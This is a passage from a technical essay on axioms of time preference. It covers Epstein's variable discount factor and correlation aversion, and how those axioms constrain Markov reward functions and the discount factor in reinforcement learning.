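| Tail robustness alone, for streams that become constant | The sum with γ > 1, and u(α)/(1 − γ) as the value of α forever | More days of cake are always better, but cake forever is worse than bread forever |

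## What the axioms give when outcomes are uncertain

Koopmans's conditions concern only sure streams, so they don't determine how an agent ranks lotteries. Any increasing function f of the discounted sum ranks sure streams as the sum does, but it can rank lotteries differently, as G² does in the machine example. A theorem about lotteries needs another condition that fixes f.

Rossman and Selden (1978), in *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility*, examined how little information is needed to determine f when there are two periods. If the agent maximises expected utility and we know how it ranks sure pairs, its attitude to second-period gambles at a single level of first-period consumption determines f, at least over the utilities that can occur at that level. Even when the ranking and this attitude are both ordinary, they can imply a strange attitude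 to risk at another level of first-period consumption. Suppose the agent ranks sure pairs by −1/x₁² − 1/x₂², a sum of period utilities. When x₁ is 10,000, it ranks gambles on x₂ by the mean of −1/x₂, so its relative risk aversion, −xu″/u′, is 2. If x₁ rises by 10 per cent, its relative risk aversion at x₂ = 22,400 must be about −4.8 under expected utility, which is a strong taste for gambling. This can happen because no condition so far stops the outcome in one period from changing the attitude to risk in another.

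### Epstein's conditions

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, added a condition of that kind. His ranking covers all lotteries over infinite streams in which each period's consumption lies between zero and some fixed maximum. Let P and Q be two such lotteries, and write (a, P) for the lottery that gives outcome a for certain and then continues with P. He assumes:

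- Expected utility: a continuous von Neumann-Morgenstern utility U represents the ranking.
- Sensitivity: the agent is not indifferent between all sure streams.
- Stationarity: for some outcome a, (a, P) is at least as good as (a, Q) if and only if P is at least as good as Q.
- Risk independence of the future from the past: the ranking of (a, P) and (a, Q) is the same for every a.

Stationarity is a stronger assumption when outcomes are uncertain than it is for sure streams. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, explains that it also requires the agent's attitude to uncertainty not to depend on when consumption takes place.

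Under the condition on risk independence, past outcomes cannot affect how the agent ranks future gambles, but future outcomes may affect how it ranks gambles on the present. Epstein notes that the condition is equivalent to letting the agent revise its plan when news arrives without knowing its past consumption, as long as it knows what assets it has accumulated. The agent can therefore still plan by dynamic programming.

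### Why the aggregator must be a straight line

Fix the first outcome at a, and treat U(a, c) as a function of the continuation c alone. Its expected value ranks lotteries over what follows a. By stationarity and risk independence, this is the same ranking as for lotteries that start at once, and the expected value of U(c) represents that one. So U(a, ·) and U(·) are two von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities for a single ranking. Such utilities can differ only in their zero and unit, which means that

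U(a, c) = v(a) + B(a)U(c), with B(a) > 0.

The constant v(a) and the multiplier B(a) may depend on a, because the argument applies to each first outcome separately.

For sure streams, the same reasoning shows only that the aggregator increases with the utility of the continuation, and the increase need not be linear. The logarithmic aggregator of Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson, for example, is concave. An agent that used their U as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility would be indifferent between a coin toss over two streams and a sure stream whose utility was halfway between those of the two streams. If the same outcome were added to the start of both options, the concavity would make the agent prefer the sure stream, and this change in preference violates stationarity.

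Applying the equation repeatedly gives Epstein's first theorem. His four conditions hold exactly when

U(x₁, x₂, …) = v(x₁) + B(x₁)v(x₂) + B(x₁)B(x₂)v(x₃) + …,

where v and B are continuous, B lies between 0 and 1, and v(a)/(1 − B(a)) is not the same for all outcomes. Economists call this Uzawa-Epstein utility, because Hirofumi Uzawa had introduced a special case without uncertainty. The ranking determines B completely. It leaves some freedom in v, to which we may add a multiple of 1 − B, but that only adds a constant to U. Kochov reaches the same kind of discounting from stationarity without assuming expected utility, so the variable discount factor does not depend on how the agent averages over chances.

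B has an upper limit because Epstein's U, which is continuous on a compact set of streams, is bounded. Suppose stream c is better than stream d. Placing a in front of both n times multiplies the difference in their utilities by B(a)ⁿ. If B(a) = 1.1, fifty repetitions make the difference more than 100 times as large, and further repetitions take it past any bound.

If B(a) were 1, the utility U of the constant stream a, a, a, ... would satisfy U = v(a) + U, so v(a) would be zero. Adding any number of a's to the front of a stream would then leave its utility unchanged. But a stream that begins with enough a's is close to the constant stream, because Epstein counts two streams as close when they are close in finitely many periods. By continuity, every stream would be as good as the constant stream, which sensitivity rules out.

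### Impatience everywhere

Let R(a) = v(a)/(1 − B(a)) be the utility of having a forever. Comparing two orders of the same outcomes gives

U(a, b, c) − U(b, a, c) = [1 − B(a)][1 − B(b)][R(a) − R(b)].

The continuation c has cancelled out, and the first two factors are positive. So if a forever is better than b forever, the agent prefers to get a before b, whatever follows. Koopmans could show this only within zones.

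In the earlier table of variable discount factors, having outcome b first is better than having outcome a first by 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.1, whatever follows, even though a contributes more in the period when it occurs.

Time perspective is the property that delay never widens the gap between two streams. Lotteries also let us express this property as a preference. Suppose again that c is better than d, and consider two coin tosses. The first gives either c immediately or d after a one-period delay, with a received in that period. The second gives either d immediately or c after the same delay, again with a received first. Because B(a) is below 1, the agent prefers the first toss, which delays the worse stream.

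Epstein considered whether this stronger result came from his notion of closeness between streams, which makes the distant future insignificant, or from the extension to lotteries. To test the first explanation, he repeated the proof with Koopmans's notion, adding the assumptions that U is bounded and that every possible first outcome makes a difference before some stream. He obtained the same formula, which left the extension to lotteries as the remaining explanation. He called the result an "intriguing demonstration" of the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience.

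The phrase suggests more than he proved, because people usually use it to mean that a delayed reward may never arrive or that they may not live to enjoy it, and the axioms include neither possibility. The impatience also holds when the agent compares streams that are certain. It comes from requiring the agent to rank lotteries by expected utility and to keep the same ranking when they are delayed. Together, these requirements tie the scale of utility at one date to the scale at the next.

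### From a variable discount factor to a constant one

Epstein's second theorem adds one more condition. Take any two lotteries over the outcomes of the first two periods, and let the same sure continuation follow both. Their ranking must not depend on what that continuation is. Given the other four conditions, this holds if and only if

U(x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …,

with 0 < γ < 1 and u continuous and not constant. The condition is Koopmans's condition on two-period trade-offs with lotteries in place of sure pairs, and only now does the expected discounted sum follow from the axioms.

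If the condition required only that preferences over gambles on the first period alone be independent of what follows, B could still vary, as long as it equaled a constant plus a multiple of v. The function of Epstein and Hynes in the previous section is an example. With v = −k and B = k, its recursion is U = −k₁(1 − U′), where U′ is the utility of the continuation. Since 1 − U′ is always positive, the agent ranks first-period gambles by the mean of k₁ whatever the continuation, but its two-period trade-offs still depend on the continuation.

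Restricted to sure streams, the new condition makes the first two periods separable from the rest, and the risk independence of the future makes all periods from the second on separable from the first. These two sets of periods overlap, as Gorman's theorem requires, so utility must be an increasing function F of a sum of terms. The lottery version of the condition then requires F to be linear or exponential. A linear F keeps the sum and makes B constant, while an exponential F turns the sum into a product.

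Decision analysts who worked with finitely many attributes or periods had found the same pair of formulas. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, states the result for three or more attributes. Suppose that trade-offs between one attribute and each of the others do not depend on the rest, and that this one attribute is utility independent of all the others. Then utility takes one of two forms:

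u = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ, or 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Each utility runs from 0 to 1, each weight kᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and k is a nonzero constant greater than −1. With only two attributes, each need only be utility independent of the other.

The two-attribute case applies Epstein's key step in both directions. With x₁ fixed, u is a straight-line function of u₂, and with x₂ fixed, of u₁. So u must equal k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Ku₁u₂ for some constant K. If K is zero, this is a sum. Otherwise, adding a constant turns it into a product. Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, credits Richard Meyer's papers of 1970 and 1972 with the corresponding result for time periods. Meyer also wrote a chapter on preferences over time in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook.

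Epstein notes in a footnote that the product form is impossible in his setting. If utility were a product, the first outcome would multiply the utility of the rest by B(a) and add nothing to it. Every B(a) is below some number less than 1, so multiplying infinitely many of these factors would make the utility of every stream zero, and the agent would be indifferent among all streams. With three periods there are only three factors, so this problem does not arise.

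An infinite horizon does not by itself exclude the product. Harvey lets U be an increasing function of a weighted sum over infinitely many periods and proves that, if utility independence holds between two periods, this function must be linear or exponential. The exponential is a product of infinitely many factors, which approach 1 as the weights shrink. Harvey's axioms allow it because they do not require stationarity for lotteries. Exponential utility violates that condition because delay shrinks the sum and so reduces the agent's aversion to risk.

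### The cost of adding

An agent with additive utility must be indifferent between the two coin tosses that illustrated additive independence. One, the matched coin, gives rewards (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the other, the alternating coin, gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both have the expected value ½[u(1) + u(0)](1 + γ) for any u and γ, so the agent cannot prefer the alternating coin because the matched coin may leave it with nothing in both periods.

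Epstein and Tanny generalized the comparison in *Increasing Generalized Correlation* (1980). They move probability from pairs in which one outcome is high and the other low to pairs in which both are high or both are low, keeping the odds for each period unchanged. A correlation-averse agent dislikes every such shift, and a correlation-neutral agent is indifferent to all of them. They prove that two-period utility is correlation neutral if and only if it has the form a(x₁) + b(x₂). For smooth utilities, correlation aversion means that an improvement in one period is worth less when the other period is good. Scott Richard had already used this condition to define multivariate risk aversion in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975). He showed that, of the three separable forms he studied, only the negative product satisfies it.

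Uzawa-Epstein utility can also have this property. An improvement in the second period is worth B(x₁) times what it would be worth in the first. If B falls as consumption rises, the improvement is worth less after a good first period than after a bad one. The agent therefore prefers the alternating coin, provided that a reward in the second period is an improvement. The table compares the two coins for four utilities. The last row uses v(1) = 1, v(0) = 0, B(1) = 0.8 and B(0) = 0.9, with no rewards after the second period.

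| Utility | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Matched coin | Alternating coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, k₁ = k₂ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative product, k₁ = k₂ = 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive product, k₁ = k₂ = 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Variable discount factor | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

All four agents maximise expected utility, so correlation aversion is compatible with all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In the last row, however, the agent is correlation averse only if it becomes more impatient as it grows richer, which links two attitudes that seem separate. Epstein finds this no less reasonable a priori than the opposite, and his main argument for it is that it keeps economic models stable. He considers a planner who divides a stock between consumption and investment with a random proportional return.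 Under additive utility, the capital stock generally has no stable long-run distribution except one in which it shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. With B falling, the stock settles into a distribution that does not depend on its initial level, if the rate of impatience is below the worst return at low consumption and above the best return at high consumption. In his worked example, capital ends up between 1 and 2.

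The link also makes observed choices harder to interpret. An ambiguity-averse agent cannot settle on one set of probabilities and may judge a plan by the worst set it considers possible. *Ambiguity and endogenous discounting* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2019) reports that such agents dislike positive correlation over time, as do expected-utility agents whose impatience rises with consumption. Kochov suggests a way to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose someone knows how large her tax refund will be but not when it will arrive. If she hedges to reduce that uncertainty, ambiguity aversion can explain her choice, but a variable discount factor cannot.

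### Is correlation neutrality a requirement of rationality?

One argument for neutrality is that an agent can only deliberate about so much. The book chapter *Separability* points out that an agent can evaluate just the futures of its options if this gives the same ranking as evaluating the whole world. That is a good reason to rank futures independently of the past, but Epstein's first theorem already includes that condition and still permits correlation aversion. Additivity also lets the agent choose between gambles on the next two periods without knowing what sure outcomes will follow. This is useful to an agent that cannot consider the distant future, but it doesn't show that an agent that does consider later periods is making a mistake.

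A more ambitious argument for additive independence assumes the condition it is meant to justify. It holds that u(x) should already include everything a period is worth, including any pleasure or regret carried over from other periods, so the two coins must be equally good because they offer the same odds in each period. But only the matched coin can produce a stream with no reward at all, and the claim that this difference cannot matter is additive independence itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's defence of their own axiom does not help either, because it does not apply to time.

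Epstein's correlation-averse agents have no inconsistency that others could exploit. They have transitive preferences over lotteries, keep the same preferences when the lotteries are delayed, and can plan by backward recursion. Calling them irrational would require a reason other than inconsistency, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

Correlation aversion is easiest to defend when a run of bad periods would be a calamity. Harvey describes a preference for the alternating coin as aversion to "catastrophe" and treats the attitude to such risks as a planner's value judgement. *Time discounting under uncertainty* gives the example of a firm choosing between solar and carbon technology before an election that either party is equally likely to win. A Democratic victory brings a subsidy of 10 for solar, and a Republican victory brings the same for carbon, so the manager is indifferent.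 Now suppose the subsidies are delayed by a year and the Republicans promise a tax cut worth 7 in the meantime. Carbon then pays in both years or in neither, while solar pays in one year whoever wins. A cautious manager may well choose solar, although the firm would still be indifferent under the discounted sum.

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares a single coin toss that fixes consumption in every period with a new toss each period. Over two periods, new tosses are equivalent to an even mixture of the single toss and a toss that gives opposite outcomes in the two periods, so a correlation-averse expected-utility agent prefers them to the single toss. An agent who also values early news has to weigh the earlier information from the single toss against the lost hedge. Stanca applies the idea to families whose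 children inherit their parents' earning power. Under the standard objective, the best degree of progressive taxation barely depends on how strong this inheritance is. With correlation aversion, stronger inheritance calls for more redistribution. It seems reasonable for a government to care whether poverty persists in the same families.

Experiments suggest that correlation aversion is common. Subjects in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* were correlation averse over lotteries that paid income at different dates. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* measured the attitude without assuming a particular utility model and found that subjects were correlation averse on average, both for positively and for negatively correlated lotteries. *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2020) also reports strong evidence of it from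 choices between timed payouts.

Such results are harder to interpret when the payoffs are money, because a person can save a payment or borrow against it and may care only about the total. Epstein and Tanny proved that anyone with a concave utility of a weighted total is correlation averse. A subject who treats the payments as additions to her wealth would therefore choose the alternating coin even if her utility of consumption were additive over time. The firm in the election example could likewise borrow against next year's subsidy.

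Additivity has another drawback, even without correlated risks, because the same utility curve determines both the agent's attitude to risk and its willingness to shift consumption between dates. With u(x) = √x, relative risk aversion is ½, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the agent moves consumption towards cheaper periods, is its inverse, 2. An agent with additive utility therefore cannot be both cautious about gambles and flexible about dates. Bommier (2003), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, shows that the difference between relative risk aversion and the inverse of this elasticity is related in a simple way to an index of correlation aversion. An economist who wants to set risk aversion and the elasticity separately must therefore give up correlation neutrality.

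## The same axioms applied to the reward of a learning agent

The designer of a learning agent usually has to express its goal as a reward function. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, conjectured that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues trace to a 2004 note, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives at each step.

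On some readings the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that if a goal is just a policy that fixes one action for each state, the designer can give a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. If the reward may depend on the whole history, it can express every goal that meets the four expected-utility conditions. The designer can reward each transition t after history h with u(h·t) − u(h), where u is the utility of a history and h·t is h followed by t. If the empty history has a utility of zero, these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. It is harder to determine which goals we can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

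Epstein's theorem does not quite cover the reward of a learning agent, because it assumes that any outcome can follow any other. In a decision process, the current state restricts what can happen next, and the agent chooses policies rather than streams of outcomes.

### Preferences over states and policies

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a recursion like Epstein's for this setting. He defines preferences over prospects, which are pairs (s, Π) of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. He doesn't use trajectories because they leave out what might have happened. If an agent passes close to a dangerous region without entering it, judging its trajectory requires a guess about how it would have behaved inside. He doesn't use policies alone because one policy may be better than another in one part of the environment and worse in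 a different part. A running agent only chooses between prospects that start in its current state. To compare prospects that start in different states, Pitis imagines a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", much like the designer's choice of the internal state in which to start the agent. He admits that such preferences are hard to observe.

He assumes that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or on earlier history, which he calls Markov preference. Let aΠ be the policy that takes action a and then follows Π. His seven axioms are:

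- Asymmetry: if one lottery over prospects is strictly better than another, the other is not strictly better than it.
- Negative transitivity: if P is not better than Q, and Q is not better than R, then P is not better than R.
- Expected-utility independence.
- Continuity.
- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same random process from s are equally good in s.
- Time consistency: (s, aΠ) is better than (s, aΩ) if and only if Π is better than Ω from the lottery over next states that a produces.
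- Horizon continuity: following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards has a utility that approaches that of Π as n grows.

The first four give a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility U. By time consistency, U(s, aΠ) and the mean of U(s′, Π) over the next state s′ rank continuation policies identically, so Epstein's straight-line argument applies again:

U(s, aΠ) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a)E[U(s′, Π)], with γ(s, a) > 0.

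Unlike Epstein's discount factor, γ(s, a) may exceed 1. Epstein could rule this out because his agent ranks every stream, including those that repeat one outcome forever. Pitis objects that some sequences cannot occur, and that a chess agent has no reason to evaluate an endless repetition of the move e4. Horizon continuity requires only that future reward be discounted in the long run. Suppose trying to stay on a path earns 25 and has a discount factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent slips to a place worth 80. The utility of trying to stay then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an unbounded total, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

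### The cliff example

Pitis illustrates the need for a variable discount factor with an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. He assigns utilities to seven routes, and the last column of the table gives the routes' values in a three-state model with γ = 0.9.

| Route | Assigned utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
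|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| From the middle, down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, down twice after one step | 60 | 60 |

The model ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one, which reverses the order given by the assigned utilities. Any other fixed discount factor below 1 produces the same reversal. Waiting one step on the middle path before jumping is worth 70 and jumping at once is worth 80, so the step's reward must be 70 − 80γ. The same reasoning gives 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. The difference is 10(1 − γ) per step, so staying on the middle path forever is worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is, while the assigned utilities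 make it worth 50 less.

With a variable discount factor, all seven utilities fit:

| Step | Reward | Discount factor | Reward needed at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the low path | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| From middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Along the middle path | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| From high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Along the high path | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

The example proves that the axioms permit preferences that no fixed γ can represent in this model. It is weaker evidence that anyone has such preferences, because Pitis stipulates the utilities without explaining them, and ten adjustable numbers can easily fit seven.

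He also proves a result that limits the practical damage. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a and then behaving optimally, and U*(s′) the utility of behaving optimally from the next state on. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, the reward

U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

gives an ordinary decision process in which the optimal policy is the right one and every optimal value equals the true utility. Pitis calls it the "optimizing MDP" (for Markov decision process), and no other reward has this property for the chosen γ. On the cliff, this formula gives the rewards in the last column above, and an agent trained on them correctly jumps down at once.

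The guarantee covers only optimal behaviour. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays on the high path and one that stays on the middle path each fall 100 short of the best value available from their path, but their shortfalls in true utility are 20 and 80 respectively. For a policy that repeats one step forever, the shortfall in utility is the shortfall in value times (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(s, a)), a factor that differs from path to path. A learner that never finds the optimum may therefore settle on the worse of two mistakes. The designer also has to know U* to write the reward down, and so must already have solved the problem. The result is more useful for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour, because it guarantees that any optimal behaviour the axioms allow has an ordinary reward that explains it.

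### Preferences over histories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached the same recursion from a simpler setup. Their preferences cover lotteries over finite trajectories, and they add one condition, memorylessness, to the four expected-utility axioms. It requires that putting the same trajectory in front of two lotteries that start where it ends never changes which is preferred. This combines Epstein's stationarity with his risk independence of the future from the past. Memorylessness holds exactly when each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that the utility of t followed by a trajectory τ is r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

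They also give a condition, additivity, that forces every multiplier to be 1. If part of a lottery begins with the same trajectory in both options, replacing that trajectory with another in both must not change the ranking, even if the rest of the lottery differs between the options. Suppose we compare a coin toss between τ and stopping at once with itself. Additivity lets us put t in front of τ on one side and in front of stopping on the other, so a toss between t·τ and stopping must be as good as a toss between t and τ. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) must be 1 unless u(τ) = 0. If preferences depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends, as in chess but not in gymnastics, the utility of a trajectory is simply a number for its final state minus a number for its initial state.

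Bowling and colleagues put the discount factor into the axiom itself. Their condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every transition t and all lotteries A and B over histories, the agent find these two lotteries equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

This is a way of requiring, without mentioning utility, that the gap between t·A and t·B be γ(t) times the gap between A and B. If γ(t) = 1, the agent does not care which of two equally likely histories t delays. To derive the recursion, let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, whose utility is zero. Equating the expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

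u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

With r(t) = u(t), this is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Epstein's recursion has the same form, with v(a) as the reward and B(a) as the discount factor. Epstein proved that B is below 1, whereas Bowling and colleagues assume 0 ≤ γ(t) ≤ 1 as part of their axiom. Their histories are finite, so they cannot use endless repetition to rule out larger values. They prove that without the upper limit the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. The empty history fixes the zero of utility, so r is unique except for its unit, while in Epstein's recursion one can still add a multiple of 1 − B to v.

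Bleichrodt and colleagues warned against axioms that merely restate the formula, and temporal γ-indifference comes close to doing so because it takes γ(t) as given. Memorylessness is easier to judge, since one can ask whether the past should matter without having a discount factor in mind. However, temporal γ-indifference makes it easier to infer γ(t) from an agent's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that assigns utilities, on a single scale, to making each transition once and to making it twice in a row. One step along the low path of the cliff has utility 10 and two steps have utility 19, so the second step adds 9 and the discount factor is 9/10, or 0.9.

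The variable discount factor already had a practical use. In 2017 Martha White proposed that every task specify a discount for each transition, which lets one formula cover several kinds of problem. A value of 0 ends an episode, a value of 1 everywhere gives a plain running total, and a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted sum. For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if its n-step histories are at least as good for every n beyond some point. This rule also ranks policies correctly when their average rewards per step differ.

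### What a constant γ still requires

None of these results implies that γ is the same for all transitions. Postulating it directly would be enough, but there is an equivalent condition on preferences. For any transitions t and t′ and any histories A and B, the agent must be indifferent between two coin tosses, one between t·A and t′·B and the other between t′·A and t·B. Substituting the recursion and cancelling the rewards leaves

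[γ(t) − γ(t′)][u(A) − u(B)] = 0,

so the discount factors must be equal unless the agent finds all histories equally good. This is the indifference between the matched and the alternating coin again. A designer who gives an agent a constant γ makes it correlation neutral, whether or not the goal calls for that.

In a decision process the condition is weaker. Two transitions can have the same continuation only if they end in the same state, so the swap can equalise the discount factors of such transitions but not of transitions that end in different states. The cliff agent could meet the condition if we gave the step from high to middle a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. The step would still lead to a utility of 70, and both steps that end on the middle path would have the same discount factor, but no constant γ would fit the agent. We still have to assume that the discount factor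 is the same in every state and below 1.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from tasks instead of axioms. In their account, a designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories, and then looks for a Markov reward that reproduces it. For each kind of task they found cases in which no such reward exists. One of them is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. A simplified version has two crossings that the agent reaches whichever way it turns. With Markov rewards, the value of a policy is a sum of one term per crossing, so

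V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left).

The two consistent policies therefore cannot both rank above the two inconsistent ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards also cannot express the reverse ranking, which puts the two inconsistent policies above the two consistent ones.

Memorylessness fails here because turning left at the second crossing is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. This example is a weaker objection to the hypothesis, since the policies produce the same histories, and one of Pitis's axioms excludes such preferences.

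Some failures remain even when the designer can choose γ along with the reward. To see how common they are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat the rest and did not also have to be equally good. For any finite environment, a linear program finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or shows that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

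In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because learners rarely find the best policy. They conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in each of the three classes they study.

When there are several objectives, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking is based on a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose each action earns one unit of either of two rewards, and the agent should maximise the smaller of the two expected totals. Its best action may depend on how much of each reward it has already collected, which the current state does not record.

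Their example of risk sensitivity is a preference for a reliable return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, which has a mean of 5.5. In a problem with a single step, the designer could simply lower the reward for 11. When rewards accumulate over many steps, Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward ranks policies by the expected value of a curved function of the return. Their result assumes a fixed γ. With White's transition-dependent discount, one curved function does fit, namely 1 − e^(−λG), where G is the undiscounted sum. After a reward of r, it satisfies

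u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−λr)) + e^(−λr)u(h),

which is the recursion above with a discount factor of e^(−λr). This stays at or below 1 as long as no reward is negative. At λ = 0.1 the sure 5 is worth 0.39 and the gamble 0.33.

The remaining class contains what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. An example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A designer with a complete map could penalise every step into a place with no way back. But such a reward is based on the map more than on the goal, and it would become wrong if a door were newly locked.

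### Enlarging the state

The usual reply is that these examples use too small a state. If the state includes enough of the history, a reward that depends on the past becomes Markov. Bowling and colleagues give this reply for an agent that maximises its mean return minus a penalty on the variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always returns a total of 1, so it scores 1. The agent can do this only if its state records the first reward, which takes one extra bit.

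A reward machine adds a small memory of this kind to the environment. It is a finite automaton whose state changes with events and determines the current reward function. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that the rewards are Markov once the agent observes both the environment's state and the machine's. Six machine states are enough for the instruction to keep one direction: one before the first move, one for each direction and one for failure. Without such a summary, four possible moves give over a trillion sequences of 20 moves, and a learner that treats each sequence as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Pitis constructs a state that satisfies his Markov preference by merging histories after which the agent ranks all continuations in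 the same order, but this may still leave uncountably many states.

A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place. The agent also has to know the machine's state. In one experiment in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the agent sees an image of itself on a grid, which shows the item it is standing on but not those it has already visited. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024), Hyde and Santos infer a reward machine from data by solving an integer program, without a given vocabulary of events. They test the method on small simulated worlds.

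Even a correct machine may be hard to learn from if the reward arrives only when the sequence is complete. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses a logic of sequences to build the smallest equivalent decision process. It describes a reward that comes this late as a "surprise" at the last action, and suggests rewarding promising behaviour earlier.

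Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, however much information the state includes. One example is the earlier agent that maximises the smaller of two expected totals. Over ten steps, collecting only the first reward gives totals of 10 and 0, and collecting only the second gives 0 and 10, so both policies score 0. A coin toss between them gives expected totals of 5 and 5, which score 5. Expected-utility independence requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as each of them, so no utility over histories has an expected value that matches this ranking. The variance penalty also violates independence, because mixing two equally good lotteries with different means adds variance. The extra bit allows a reward that makes hedging optimal, but no reward reproduces the penalised agent's whole ranking. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty in their example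 to temporal γ-indifference alone and overlook the violation of independence.

| Goal | Condition it violates | What the state would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Always move in the same direction | Memorylessness | The direction of the first move |
| The cliff agent's utilities, with a fixed γ | Equal discount factors | The product of all discount factors so far |
| Always be able to return | Preferences depend only on what happens | Which moves are possible from here |
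| Maximise the smaller of two expected totals | Expected-utility independence | Nothing is enough |
| Put safety first and use speed only to break ties | Continuity | Nothing is enough |

For goals like the one in the last row, the alternative is to give up the single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity and keeps completeness, transitivity, expected-utility independence and a form of memorylessness. The utility is then a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. Each event adds a list of rewards and multiplies the utility of what follows by a matrix, which may be zero if nothing afterwards matters. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, degenerate cases aside, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises any given set of deterministic policies. So several rewards can, without any memory, express the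 instruction to keep one direction, but the learner no longer has one quantity to maximise.

### γ as a preference and as a setting for learning

The axioms treat γ as part of the goal, but Pitis notes that researchers have mostly discounted at a fixed rate for convenience. A fixed γ below 1 keeps the value of an endless stream of bounded rewards finite and makes the Bellman recursion converge. Each round of updates reduces the largest error in the estimated values to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the error a thousandfold therefore takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9, 688 at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. The choice of γ also has a large effect on the values themselves. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by 11 per cent.

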